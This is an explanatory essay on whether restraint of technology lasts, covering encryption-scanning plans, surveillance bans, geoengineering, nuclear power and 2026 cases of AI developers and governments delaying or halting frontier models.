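Compulsion may also return in a different form. Employers still have to check that new staff are allowed to work in Britain, and Dunlop and Rutter expect those checks to become digital. Burt (2026) reported in September, in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*, that certified private-sector verification was close to becoming mandatory. Depending on how ministers write the rules, people who signed the petition against a government digital identity could need one from a private company to start a job.

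## What has happened to plans to scan or unlock encrypted messages?

Plans to unlock or scan private messages have been harder to end permanently than Britain's identity cards. The US government abandoned its Clipper chip by 1996, Apple cancelled a plan to check users' photographs in 2022, and EU governments dropped compulsory message scanning in 2025. Supporters of the US and EU plans later proposed new versions. In early December 2026 EU negotiators were still arguing about what companies may scan voluntarily.

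### Two ways round encryption

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. WhatsApp, for example, passes the message along but can't read it, so it can't give police the contents even if they have a warrant.

One way around encryption is key escrow, in which somebody stores a spare key that the government can obtain. The stored keys become a target for thieves and foreign spies. The other is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks a picture or text before the device encrypts it and reports anything suspicious. Scanning leaves the encryption intact, but whoever controls the list of forbidden material decides what the software looks for, and users can't easily inspect the list.

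### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip the NSA had designed for telephones. Officials wanted to give people strong encryption while still letting police tap their calls. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split between two agencies, and neither part was any use alone.

Two Clipper phones set up a new key for every call. The chip also sent a 128-bit string, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the call's key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, get both parts of the permanent key from the agencies, decrypt the call's key and listen. The receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was correct, which was meant to stop users from leaving the field out.

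Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a way to defeat this check in 1994. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 will pass. Blaze's computer tried random strings until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. The sender could then use the government's own encryption with a fake access field that police couldn't use to read the message. The wait made the method impractical for phone calls but not for stored files or email. The flaw showed that a secretly designed system could fail at its main purpose, and that outsiders might find the fault first. It didn't show that escrow was impossible, because a longer checksum would have made the attack much harder.

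By then Clipper was already unpopular. About 50,000 people signed a petition against it, and in a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans who heard a description of the chip opposed it. Technology companies doubted that foreign customers would buy products whose keys the American government held. Private buyers could refuse the chip, and nearly all did. Criminals could instead use PGP, free encryption software that had been available since 1991. The government made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994 and bought some of the phones itself, but by 1996 the project had effectively ended.

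The administration then proposed escrow in software and used export controls to press companies to build in access for the authorities. It largely gave up those controls in 2000. Clipper is a mixed example of restraint because, although the government wanted it badly, it failed as much from a lack of customers as from protest. A determinist could also call the episode a failed attempt to restrain encryption, a useful technology that spread even though the world's most powerful state tried to control it.

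### Apple's plan to check photographs

Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, applied to photos that people were about to upload to its iCloud storage service. Apple could already read those photos, so it could have checked them on its own servers, as other companies did. It argued that checking them on the phone was more private, because Apple would learn nothing about innocent photos.

The phone would convert each photograph into a number, called a hash, designed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly altered the picture. It would compare this hash with those of known child abuse images listed by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. The phone would then attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload. Neither the phone nor Apple could determine from one voucher whether the picture had matched. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could open the matching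 vouchers, and an employee would check the pictures before reporting the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

The threshold protected well against chance errors. If the software wrongly matched one photograph in a million, a person with 100,000 photographs would have about a one in ten chance of at least one false match, but almost no chance of 30 false matches. The threshold was less certain to protect against deliberate tricks. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's phones and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that a second check on its servers, and then a human reviewer, would catch such fakes.

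The main objection was that a government might order Apple to add banned political images to the list, which better software could not prevent. Apple promised to refuse, but that promise was hard to rely on because once the system existed, Apple could no longer say it was technically unable to comply. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued later in 2021 that scanning on devices amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's phones.

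Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. On the day the cancellation became public, Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts iCloud photos end to end. It kept a milder feature that warns children about nude pictures in messages and does not report anyone to the authorities.

This was a real case of restraint, since the software was nearly ready and Apple had publicly defended it. It also had a downside. In 2023 Apple sent the American clearing house 267 reports of suspected child abuse material, while Meta's services sent more than 30 million. Many reports are duplicates, and Meta runs social networks as well as private chats, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But Apple's customers very likely store and share much more of this material than Apple reports. In 2024 victims sued Apple for abandoning the plan.

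In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data covered by Advanced Data Protection, its stronger encryption feature, and Apple withdrew the feature from British customers the next month. American officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order, limited to British users. Britons lost the feature without a vote in Parliament on that decision, and the public learned of the orders only through leaks.

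### Europe's long argument over scanning

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed in May 2022 that authorities be able to order messaging services to search for child abuse material. These "detection orders" could have covered end-to-end encrypted services, which in practice would have had to scan messages on users' devices. Opponents called the proposal "Chat Control".

The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages in 2023 and wanted a judge to approve any detection order. The national governments in the Council took two years longer to reach a position. They needed the support of 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a few large countries could block an agreement, as European Newsroom's *Privacy vs child protection* explains.

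Belgium, which was chairing the Council, withdrew the proposal in June 2024 because it lacked the votes. Hungary had to cancel a vote on its own version that autumn when the Netherlands declined to support it, according to heise online's *Surveillance dossier in the EU Council*. A second Hungarian attempt failed in December. Denmark planned a vote for 14 October 2025 but dropped it after Germany refused to support the proposal. Denmark then gave up on compulsory scanning, according to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025). On 26 November 2025 the governments agreed that companies should be permanently allowed, but not required, to scan.

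EFF welcomed the end of forced scanning of encrypted messages but objected to other parts of the governments' position. The dispute had moved to voluntary scanning, which needs a legal exemption because EU privacy rules have covered messaging services since December 2020. A temporary law had provided that exemption since 2021 and was due to expire on 3 April 2026.

#### A majority voted no, and the law passed

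In March 2026 the Parliament first backed a shorter and narrower extension of the temporary law. When talks with the governments failed, it rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption lapsed. The day after it lapsed, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

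In July the governments sent the measure back to the Parliament for a second reading, where a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members rejects it. Rejection therefore required 360 votes, regardless of attendance. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the measure, reports in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that more than 100 members were absent from the session, the last before the summer break. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject the text, which was too few to block it. An amendment to forbid scanning for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, also failed, with 346 votes in favor and 254 against.

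Opponents did win one important change. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover scanning on the device, which takes place before encryption. Without them, a company might have argued that it could scan a message because it was not yet encrypted. France accepted the law but called the wording "very broad" in a statement included in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

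#### The law in early December 2026

The new temporary law has applied since 31 July 2026 and will expire on 3 April 2028. It lets services look for known abuse images, previously unknown ones and signs of grooming in messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. A person must confirm suspected grooming or a previously unknown image before the company reports it. The law doesn't require any company to scan and doesn't cover audio. The companies scanning under it are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

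Negotiators have not agreed on the permanent law. The governments want voluntary scanning to continue for good, and at least nine of them want it to cover new images and grooming as well as known images. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament's negotiators would accept compulsory searches, but only for known material and only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval. The Parliament's version is therefore stricter with companies but less intrusive for most users.

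In June the two sides provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, but a document leaked on 1 December reopened the issue. Reuter describes a warning from the German Bar Association that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association believes this could allow companies to scan messages on the device. National ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought that far from certain. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force.

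#### The case for scanning

The case for scanning is serious because abuse images can circulate for years, and each new viewer harms the victim again. Software can match known images without a person reading ordinary messages, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, considers the method effective and compatible with privacy. Reports from companies also start many investigations. When the exemption was about to lapse in March, the head of Europol, the EU police agency, warned that investigations would suffer, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

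This is a problem for the Parliament's plan, because if police may search only suspects' messages, they need another way to find suspects, and scanning is often how they first learn of an offender. On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

The argument for scanning is strongest for known images, where software looks for matches with images that people have already checked. Software that looks for grooming has to interpret conversations, and it will sometimes flag innocent ones. Children also use encryption, and according to the temporary law, victims need confidential ways to talk to trusted adults and lawyers. Opponents add that the Commission's own review of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish that mass scanning is proportionate. Nearly 600 scientists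 signed an open letter against the plan before the ambassadors' meeting, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

### Opponents have to keep winning

In all three contests the technology existed or was nearly ready, and in two of them powerful governments wanted it. Opponents had to defeat every new version because supporters needed to get only one through. If opponents had a 90 per cent chance of winning each contest, they would have only about a 35 per cent chance of winning ten in a row, and they would eventually lose if the attempts never stopped.

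That calculation is the best argument for calling scanning inevitable, but it assumes that the odds stay the same and that supporters keep asking for the same thing. In Europe, they asked for less over time. The 2022 proposal would have forced encrypted services to scan messages, whereas the 2026 law permits scanning and excludes encrypted services. If the Irish proposal succeeds, a company might be able to scan messages before encrypting them, but it could still decline. Persistence has helped supporters get a law, though a much weaker one than they first wanted. That outcome is better evidence for soft determinism than for a fixed path.

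Supporters may also need more than one success. Clipper became a federal standard and still failed, because nobody had to buy it. The EU's law is temporary, so its supporters will have to win again by April 2028 unless a permanent law replaces it. Its expiry date puts the burden on those who want to scan, whereas the expiry date on California's moratorium on face matching put the burden on those who wanted to keep the restriction. A compulsory and permanent scanning system would gain the kind of momentum Hughes described and be much harder to undo.

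Opponents' claims of success need similar caution. EDRi called the July vote a "triumph" although the measure had passed. That is a fair description of the vote's protection for encryption, but five months later that protection was in doubt again in the permanent law. Police also have ways to read messages without changing the encryption. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case when an outside contractor got into the phone. Breaking into phones one at a time costs far more than scanning everyone's messages, so such methods give police only part of what the defeated plans would have given them.

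## When does restraint on surveillance technology last?

Restraint on surveillance technology has lasted longest where an outsider could enforce it or where the technology's users had little to lose from it. It has also stayed local, as in San Francisco and Illinois. By 2022, at least 97 countries had some form of AI surveillance.

The table lists 17 cases from the preceding sections. Baltimore and San Diego each shut down a system twice, so their rows give both periods.

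| Restricted use | Means | How long | Displacement | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face searches, San Francisco | City ordinance | Since May 2019 | Partly, through other agencies | In force |
| Police face searches, New Orleans | City ordinance | 19 months | Yes, live alerts from a private group | Loosened in 2022 |
| Face matching on police body cameras, California | Three-year moratorium | Three years | None known | Expired in January 2023 |
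| Live face recognition by police, EU | Statute | Since February 2025 | Partly, searches of stored images stay legal | In force, with exceptions |
| Live face recognition, South Wales | Court ruling | Until police met the court's conditions | Not needed | Expanding across Britain |
| Face scans by companies, Illinois | Statute with a right to sue | Since 2008 | Little inside the state | In force, with lower damages |
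| Facebook's face tagging | Lawsuits and a company decision | Since November 2021 | Partly, Apple and Google sort photos by face | Off, but Meta has written similar software for glasses |
| Clearview's private sales | Court settlement | Since 2022 | Yes, through PimEyes | In force; police sales continue |
| Plate readers, San Diego | Council vote | Under three years for an earlier camera network; now since November 2026 | None known | Removal about to start |
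| Flock plate readers, Denver | End of contract | Since February 2026 | Yes, through Axon | Plate reading continues under tighter rules |
| Total Information Awareness | Congress cut the funding | Since 2003 | Yes, research moved to other agencies | No acknowledged successor |
| NSA bulk phone records | Leak, court ruling and statute | Since November 2015 | Partly, through a narrower program and other sources | Ended |
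| Baltimore's planes | Public anger, then a city decision and a court ruling | Under four years; now since October 2020 | None known | Grounded |
| British identity cards | Election and repeal | Since 2010 | Partly, through login services and private checks | Second plan cancelled in July |
| Clipper chip | Protest and a lack of buyers | Since 1996 | Partly, police break into single phones | Abandoned |
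| Apple's photo scanning | Criticism and a company decision | Since September 2021 | None known | Cancelled |
| Compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, EU | Too few votes among governments | Since the 2022 proposal | Partly, through voluntary scanning | Not adopted; talks continue |

### How well the two theories predicted these outcomes

Thirteen of the 17 restraints are still in place, at least formally, and nine have lasted five years or more. Determinists would expect most to have been brief. Two of the nine are weaker evidence against determinism, because the research behind Total Information Awareness continued with hardly a break and Clipper failed partly because nobody wanted to buy it. A strict determinist has trouble explaining the other seven.

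The evidence on displacement gives determinism more support. In 11 cases, at least part of the restricted function came back by another route, though the amount was often small, as with the face searches that Austin's police got from a neighbouring force.

The evidence on design is mixed. Flock shortened its standard storage period, Britain's second identity plan had no central register, and scanning under Europe's law went from compulsory to voluntary. Constructivists would predict all three changes. But San Diego's second camera network and the live alerts in New Orleans were more powerful than the systems opponents had stopped.

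The best evidence for constructivism comes from places where the same products are on sale but practice differs. Madison Square Garden's owner scans faces in New York but not in Chicago, and Illinois has differed from Indiana for 18 years. The ends of Clipper, which few customers wanted, and the NSA's second phone program, which produced little, are harder for constructivism to explain, because well-organised opposition was not the main reason for either.

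Soft determinism fits the whole table better than either strong theory. Pressure to use these tools keeps returning, and laws and campaigns have changed how much of it succeeds and in what form. Illinois is the clearest exception because the difference there has lasted so long.

### Which explanations fit the lasting cases?

Some explanations fit the seventeen cases better than others, but there are too few cases to separate seven possible causes, particularly when several occur together. The Illinois Act, for example, gives people a right to sue, has no end date and binds only private companies, and any of these might explain why it has lasted.

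Whether restraint lasts seems to depend heavily on how much the user gained from the technology. The NSA gave up a phone program that had only twice produced information the FBI didn't already have, and Facebook gave up a convenience that earned it little. The best counterexample is San Diego, where the council voted to remove plate readers that police credited with more than 400 arrests, but that vote is only weeks old. None of the 17 cases clearly shows a user going ten years without either a tool of proven high value or a substitute for it.

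Substitutes made some restraints easier to accept. The NSA had other ways to collect communications, and British departments could build a shared login. American agencies can also buy data from commercial brokers, and such purchases escape some of the limits on data the government collects itself, according to beSpacific's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* (2026). A restraint that lasts because another tool serves the same purpose protects people less than its duration suggests. Illinois is again a counterexample, because its law has held even though a shop there has no equally cheap way to pick out one banned customer among thousands.

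Scandals have started restraints more often than they have sustained them. News reports grounded Baltimore's surveillance planes in 2016, and residents' anger helped switch off San Diego's streetlight cameras in 2020, but both cities approved new systems within four years. More wrongful arrests came to light after 2021, yet hardly any more cities banned face searches. The Illinois Act has lasted, although few people now remember the fingerprint payment company whose bankruptcy prompted it.

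An enforceable private right to sue has the best record of the legal tools, at least against companies. Sony kept a robot dog out of Illinois, where people have such a right, without anyone suing it. San Francisco's police broke the city's ban and faced no consequences from the city, and New Orleans's police went beyond even their loosened rules. Restraints can also work without private lawsuits. Texas's attorney general won a large settlement from Meta, and Britain's identity cards did not return after Parliament repealed the law.

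End dates can help either supporters or opponents of surveillance. California's moratorium on face matching expired, as did the NSA's authority to collect phone records. An end date on a surveillance power gives opponents another chance to defeat it, but they can lose, as EU privacy campaigners did when the scanning exemption returned in July.

Having few vendors helps restraint last only if those vendors control the product. Apple could end photo scanning on iPhones by itself. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could not end police face searches by withdrawing, because specialist firms supplied the technology. Flock's dominance made it an easy target and meant that a change in how long it stored data could affect thousands of towns. But its dominance also let cities like Denver satisfy critics by changing supplier.

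Cross-party opposition probably made some restraints broader. Republican governors restricted license plate cameras in Texas and Florida while Democratic cities were cancelling contracts for them, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats together repealed Britain's identity card law. But only Democrats sponsored the 2026 bill to halt federal face recognition, and it has not passed. A local restraint can last without support from both parties. San Francisco is one of the most Democratic cities in the country, and its ban on face recognition has lasted more than seven years.

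### Most surveillance tools spread without a famous fight

People wrote about these 17 cases because somebody fought over them, so the cases cannot show how often restraint happens. The United States has more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, but only a little over 20 cities and counties, some of them large, have banned police face searches. About 97 per cent of Flock's police customers had kept their contracts as of the end of August.

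Some restraint also goes unrecorded, because a town council that quietly turns down a camera salesman leaves no campaign for journalists to cover. Quiet purchases go unrecorded too, and with Flock in more than 5,000 communities, they are probably much more common. Selection is less of a problem for comparisons such as the one between Illinois and Indiana, which can show that a law worked even if few states would pass one.

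Worldwide counts of AI surveillance include places where nobody opposed it. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) updated an index of four kinds of tool: facial recognition, networked "safe cities", data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. He found AI surveillance in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. More than 80 countries used Chinese technology, and two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, had nearly 40 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras. Counting countries doesn't measure how heavily each one uses these tools, but it does show that democracies as a group have not abstained.

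Good results do not fully explain this spread. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and Feldstein reports that crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next few years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". If competition led governments to adopt only tools that worked, we would expect them to have waited for better evidence. They may instead have bought the equipment for reassurance, or to copy their neighbours.

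For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected company announcements and news reports from 2008 to 2021, used software to pick out likely sales of surveillance AI, and had people check each one. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was close behind with 215.

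They then compared this trade with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology. Relative to those products, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI, especially from China. These autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy it from China in years of protest and unrest. This pattern did not appear in strong democracies or in imports of other advanced technologies.

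In the raw averages, strong democracies made 18.2 deals each and other countries made 8.5, because strong democracies tend to be richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. So autocracies have unusually high demand for surveillance AI, but democracies bought more of it. These figures count deals, not cameras or money, and the data stop in 2021. For commercial spyware, a later estimate comes from the British government, which judged in April 2026 that roughly 100 countries had bought it, according to HEAL Security.

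In China, government demand also helped the technology improve. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest and benefited AI innovation. Such demand seriously limits what a city can achieve by abstaining. San Francisco's ban did little to slow the development of face matching, because other customers kept paying for it.

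A boycott by one country's suppliers probably would not have stopped the trade either. Feldstein describes Saudi Arabia buying safe-city systems from Huawei of China, face recognition cameras from NEC of Japan and surveillance systems from BAE of Britain. Most governments that can afford it buy from more than one supplier.

The worldwide figures therefore support determinism about the spread of surveillance technology in general, but constructivism about its use, since a country's political institutions help predict when it buys the technology and from whom.

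### Larger temptations outside surveillance

When they hold back, surveillance users give up arrests, convenience or sales. Some people have held back technologies that seem worth far more. The research group AI Impacts has studied three of these technologies, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws common lessons from case studies by Jeffrey Heninger.

One example of restraint is geoengineering, here meaning spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists hardly published on the subject until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. Output then rose from one or two papers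 a year to more than 50 by 2009. Opponents still prevented both of the outdoor experiments that researchers attempted after 2010. That is part of the reason nobody has shown that the method is safe, and governments hesitate to use it without such evidence.

The nuclear study covers whole countries. In the United States, stricter and frequently changing safety rules helped make reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal power with cheaper nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year, or $20 on each of 800 million megawatt-hours. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution, though only about 2,000 if nuclear power replaced gas. Germany accepted about 1,100 extra deaths a year when it closed half its reactors. France, with access to much the same technology,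 gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that such trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved at least 720,000 years of life. AI Impacts blames the lopsided incentives of review boards, since people condemn a board that approves a harmful trial but rarely notice the patients who died because a board refused a useful one.

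Restraint in these three cases, as with the Illinois Act, depended on somebody with the power to refuse. They differ from most of the surveillance cases in that stopping use also slowed development. Builders of nuclear reactors had few orders, so they had little chance to learn how to make reactors cheaper. Face recognition had plenty of other buyers and kept improving.

#### Was anyone really tempted?

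AI Impacts' own main reason for doubt is that it's unclear who could have captured all this value. A drug company that finished its trial two months early would not necessarily have sold many more vaccines. Cleaner air benefits everyone who breathes it, but the owner of a nuclear plant can't charge them for it. The study estimates that one large country would gain a net total of about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide benefit. Geoengineering also works within months or years, so a government loses little by waiting until warming becomes more expensive.

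Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) similarly reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. If few are able or eager to act alone, the fact that nobody has acted is weaker evidence of restraint. Surveillance cases involve much less money but are better evidence of restraint, because users benefit directly, as when a detective finds a suspect or a shop stops a thief.

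Recent events suggest that even long restraints weaken as the potential gain rises. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, and 94 per cent of voters rejected new ones in 2011. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for their return. The government cited energy security and rising demand, including from data centres. The law doesn't authorise any reactor, and construction is years away. Italy had also kept importing nuclear electricity from its neighbours, so its restraint had partly shifted nuclear generation abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology firms that need power for data centres are among the main backers of a nuclear revival in the United States.

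The taboo on geoengineering is weakening too. More than 250 people attended a summit on it in Iceland in October, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Joshua Elliott, who directs the initiative that organised it, argued that existing climate efforts can no longer lead to a safe future. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up wants to sell to governments. But research still lags far behind investment. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, proposes 45 research activities because nobody yet knows whether the world could use the method responsibly.

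### A longer list of paths not taken

Three studies are a small sample, and AI Impacts chose them because they looked like restraint. Matthijs Maas, who also collected the pre-industrial cases of divergence, has tried to search more widely and has assembled about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology.

Maas gives examples of abandoned weapons programmes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Maas argues that historians tend to overlook such decisions because failures of arms control are more memorable than weapons that nobody built. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked.

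Maas's cases are a fair correction to the impression that states always build whatever they can, but many do not involve turning down an attractive technology. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, apparently because nobody had thought of it. High costs helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the weak batteries of the time seem at least as likely an explanation.

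Maas describes the list as preliminary, says many entries need much more investigation, and calls the ratings of each restraint's strength subjective. Even if all 160 entries proved accurate, the list could not be used to calculate a success rate for restraint, because it leaves out cases where people were tempted by a technology and went ahead.

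## Has anyone held back capable AI systems so far?

A few companies and governments have held back capable AI systems, usually for weeks or months. In 2026 Anthropic kept one model from the general public for about two months and postponed the training of another by at least six weeks. The US government forced two of the company's models offline for nearly three weeks. Residents have also stopped some of the data centres AI companies want to build. There is little sign that any of this has slowed the field as a whole.

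### Models that developers released late or in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model nine months later. The delay left some time for research on misuse, but it did not keep the model's abilities from anyone who looked for them, because two graduate students had built a copy and put it online before the full release.

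In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations could use it to secure their own software first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

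On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed general access by about two months and also changed the product, since the public never got the hacking ability without the safeguards. A company seven months ahead of the trend can probably wait two months without losing its lead, so this is only modest evidence about what a developer will give up when a rival is close behind.

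### The US government switched off two models in June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

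The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

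The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model that was already on sale. Officials did it within hours, using export powers that were not written for AI. But they stopped only two products. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals, and the order did not require anyone to stop training. Neither the company nor the public could properly check the reasons for the order, which is a problem with such powers.

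### How much did Anthropic's training delay slow AI?

In the best-known recent case of restraint on development, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Amodei did not cite an incident as the reason. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

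A delay can be expensive for one company and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with a computer model in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. Its forecasters compared when particular capabilities arrive in the model with and without a policy, and reported the median of a wide range of results. For the six-week training delay, Lifland gives a median postponement of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

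The number is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models for six weeks, so they should start the big run in January with better methods than they had in November.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. The 14-day wait could matter more than the longer delay because it would recur with every new model. Lifland's group estimates that observing this wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second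 by three and a half to five months. For that estimate, the forecasters generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

These figures come from a speculative model, and the group that built it wants much longer delays. In July, the group proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Still, the basic point does not depend on the exact numbers. A company that delays one training run while continuing its research loses much less than six weeks of progress.

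In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so the pause has hardly had time to affect customers. It also covers only part of deployment, since Anthropic can still use new models for its own research once the 14 days are over.

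### Have other companies slowed down?

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced a pause. The idea now has far more support inside the industry. Musk and Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many employees of the leading developers have since signed a letter asking for the ability to pace development, and that Anthropic endorsed it.

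Support has not yet led to much delay. OpenAI, for example, was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but that technology follows profit unless regulation changes what is profitable. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. That gives the company an interest in a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic later delayed its own training without a promise from anyone else.

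The companies have made one joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. Audits may make models safer, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies improve them.

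### What the law can stop

The European Union can keep a model off its market. The American state laws mostly make developers disclose what they are doing.

| Law | What it does | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU market |
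| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days; protects whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027, makes developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | No |

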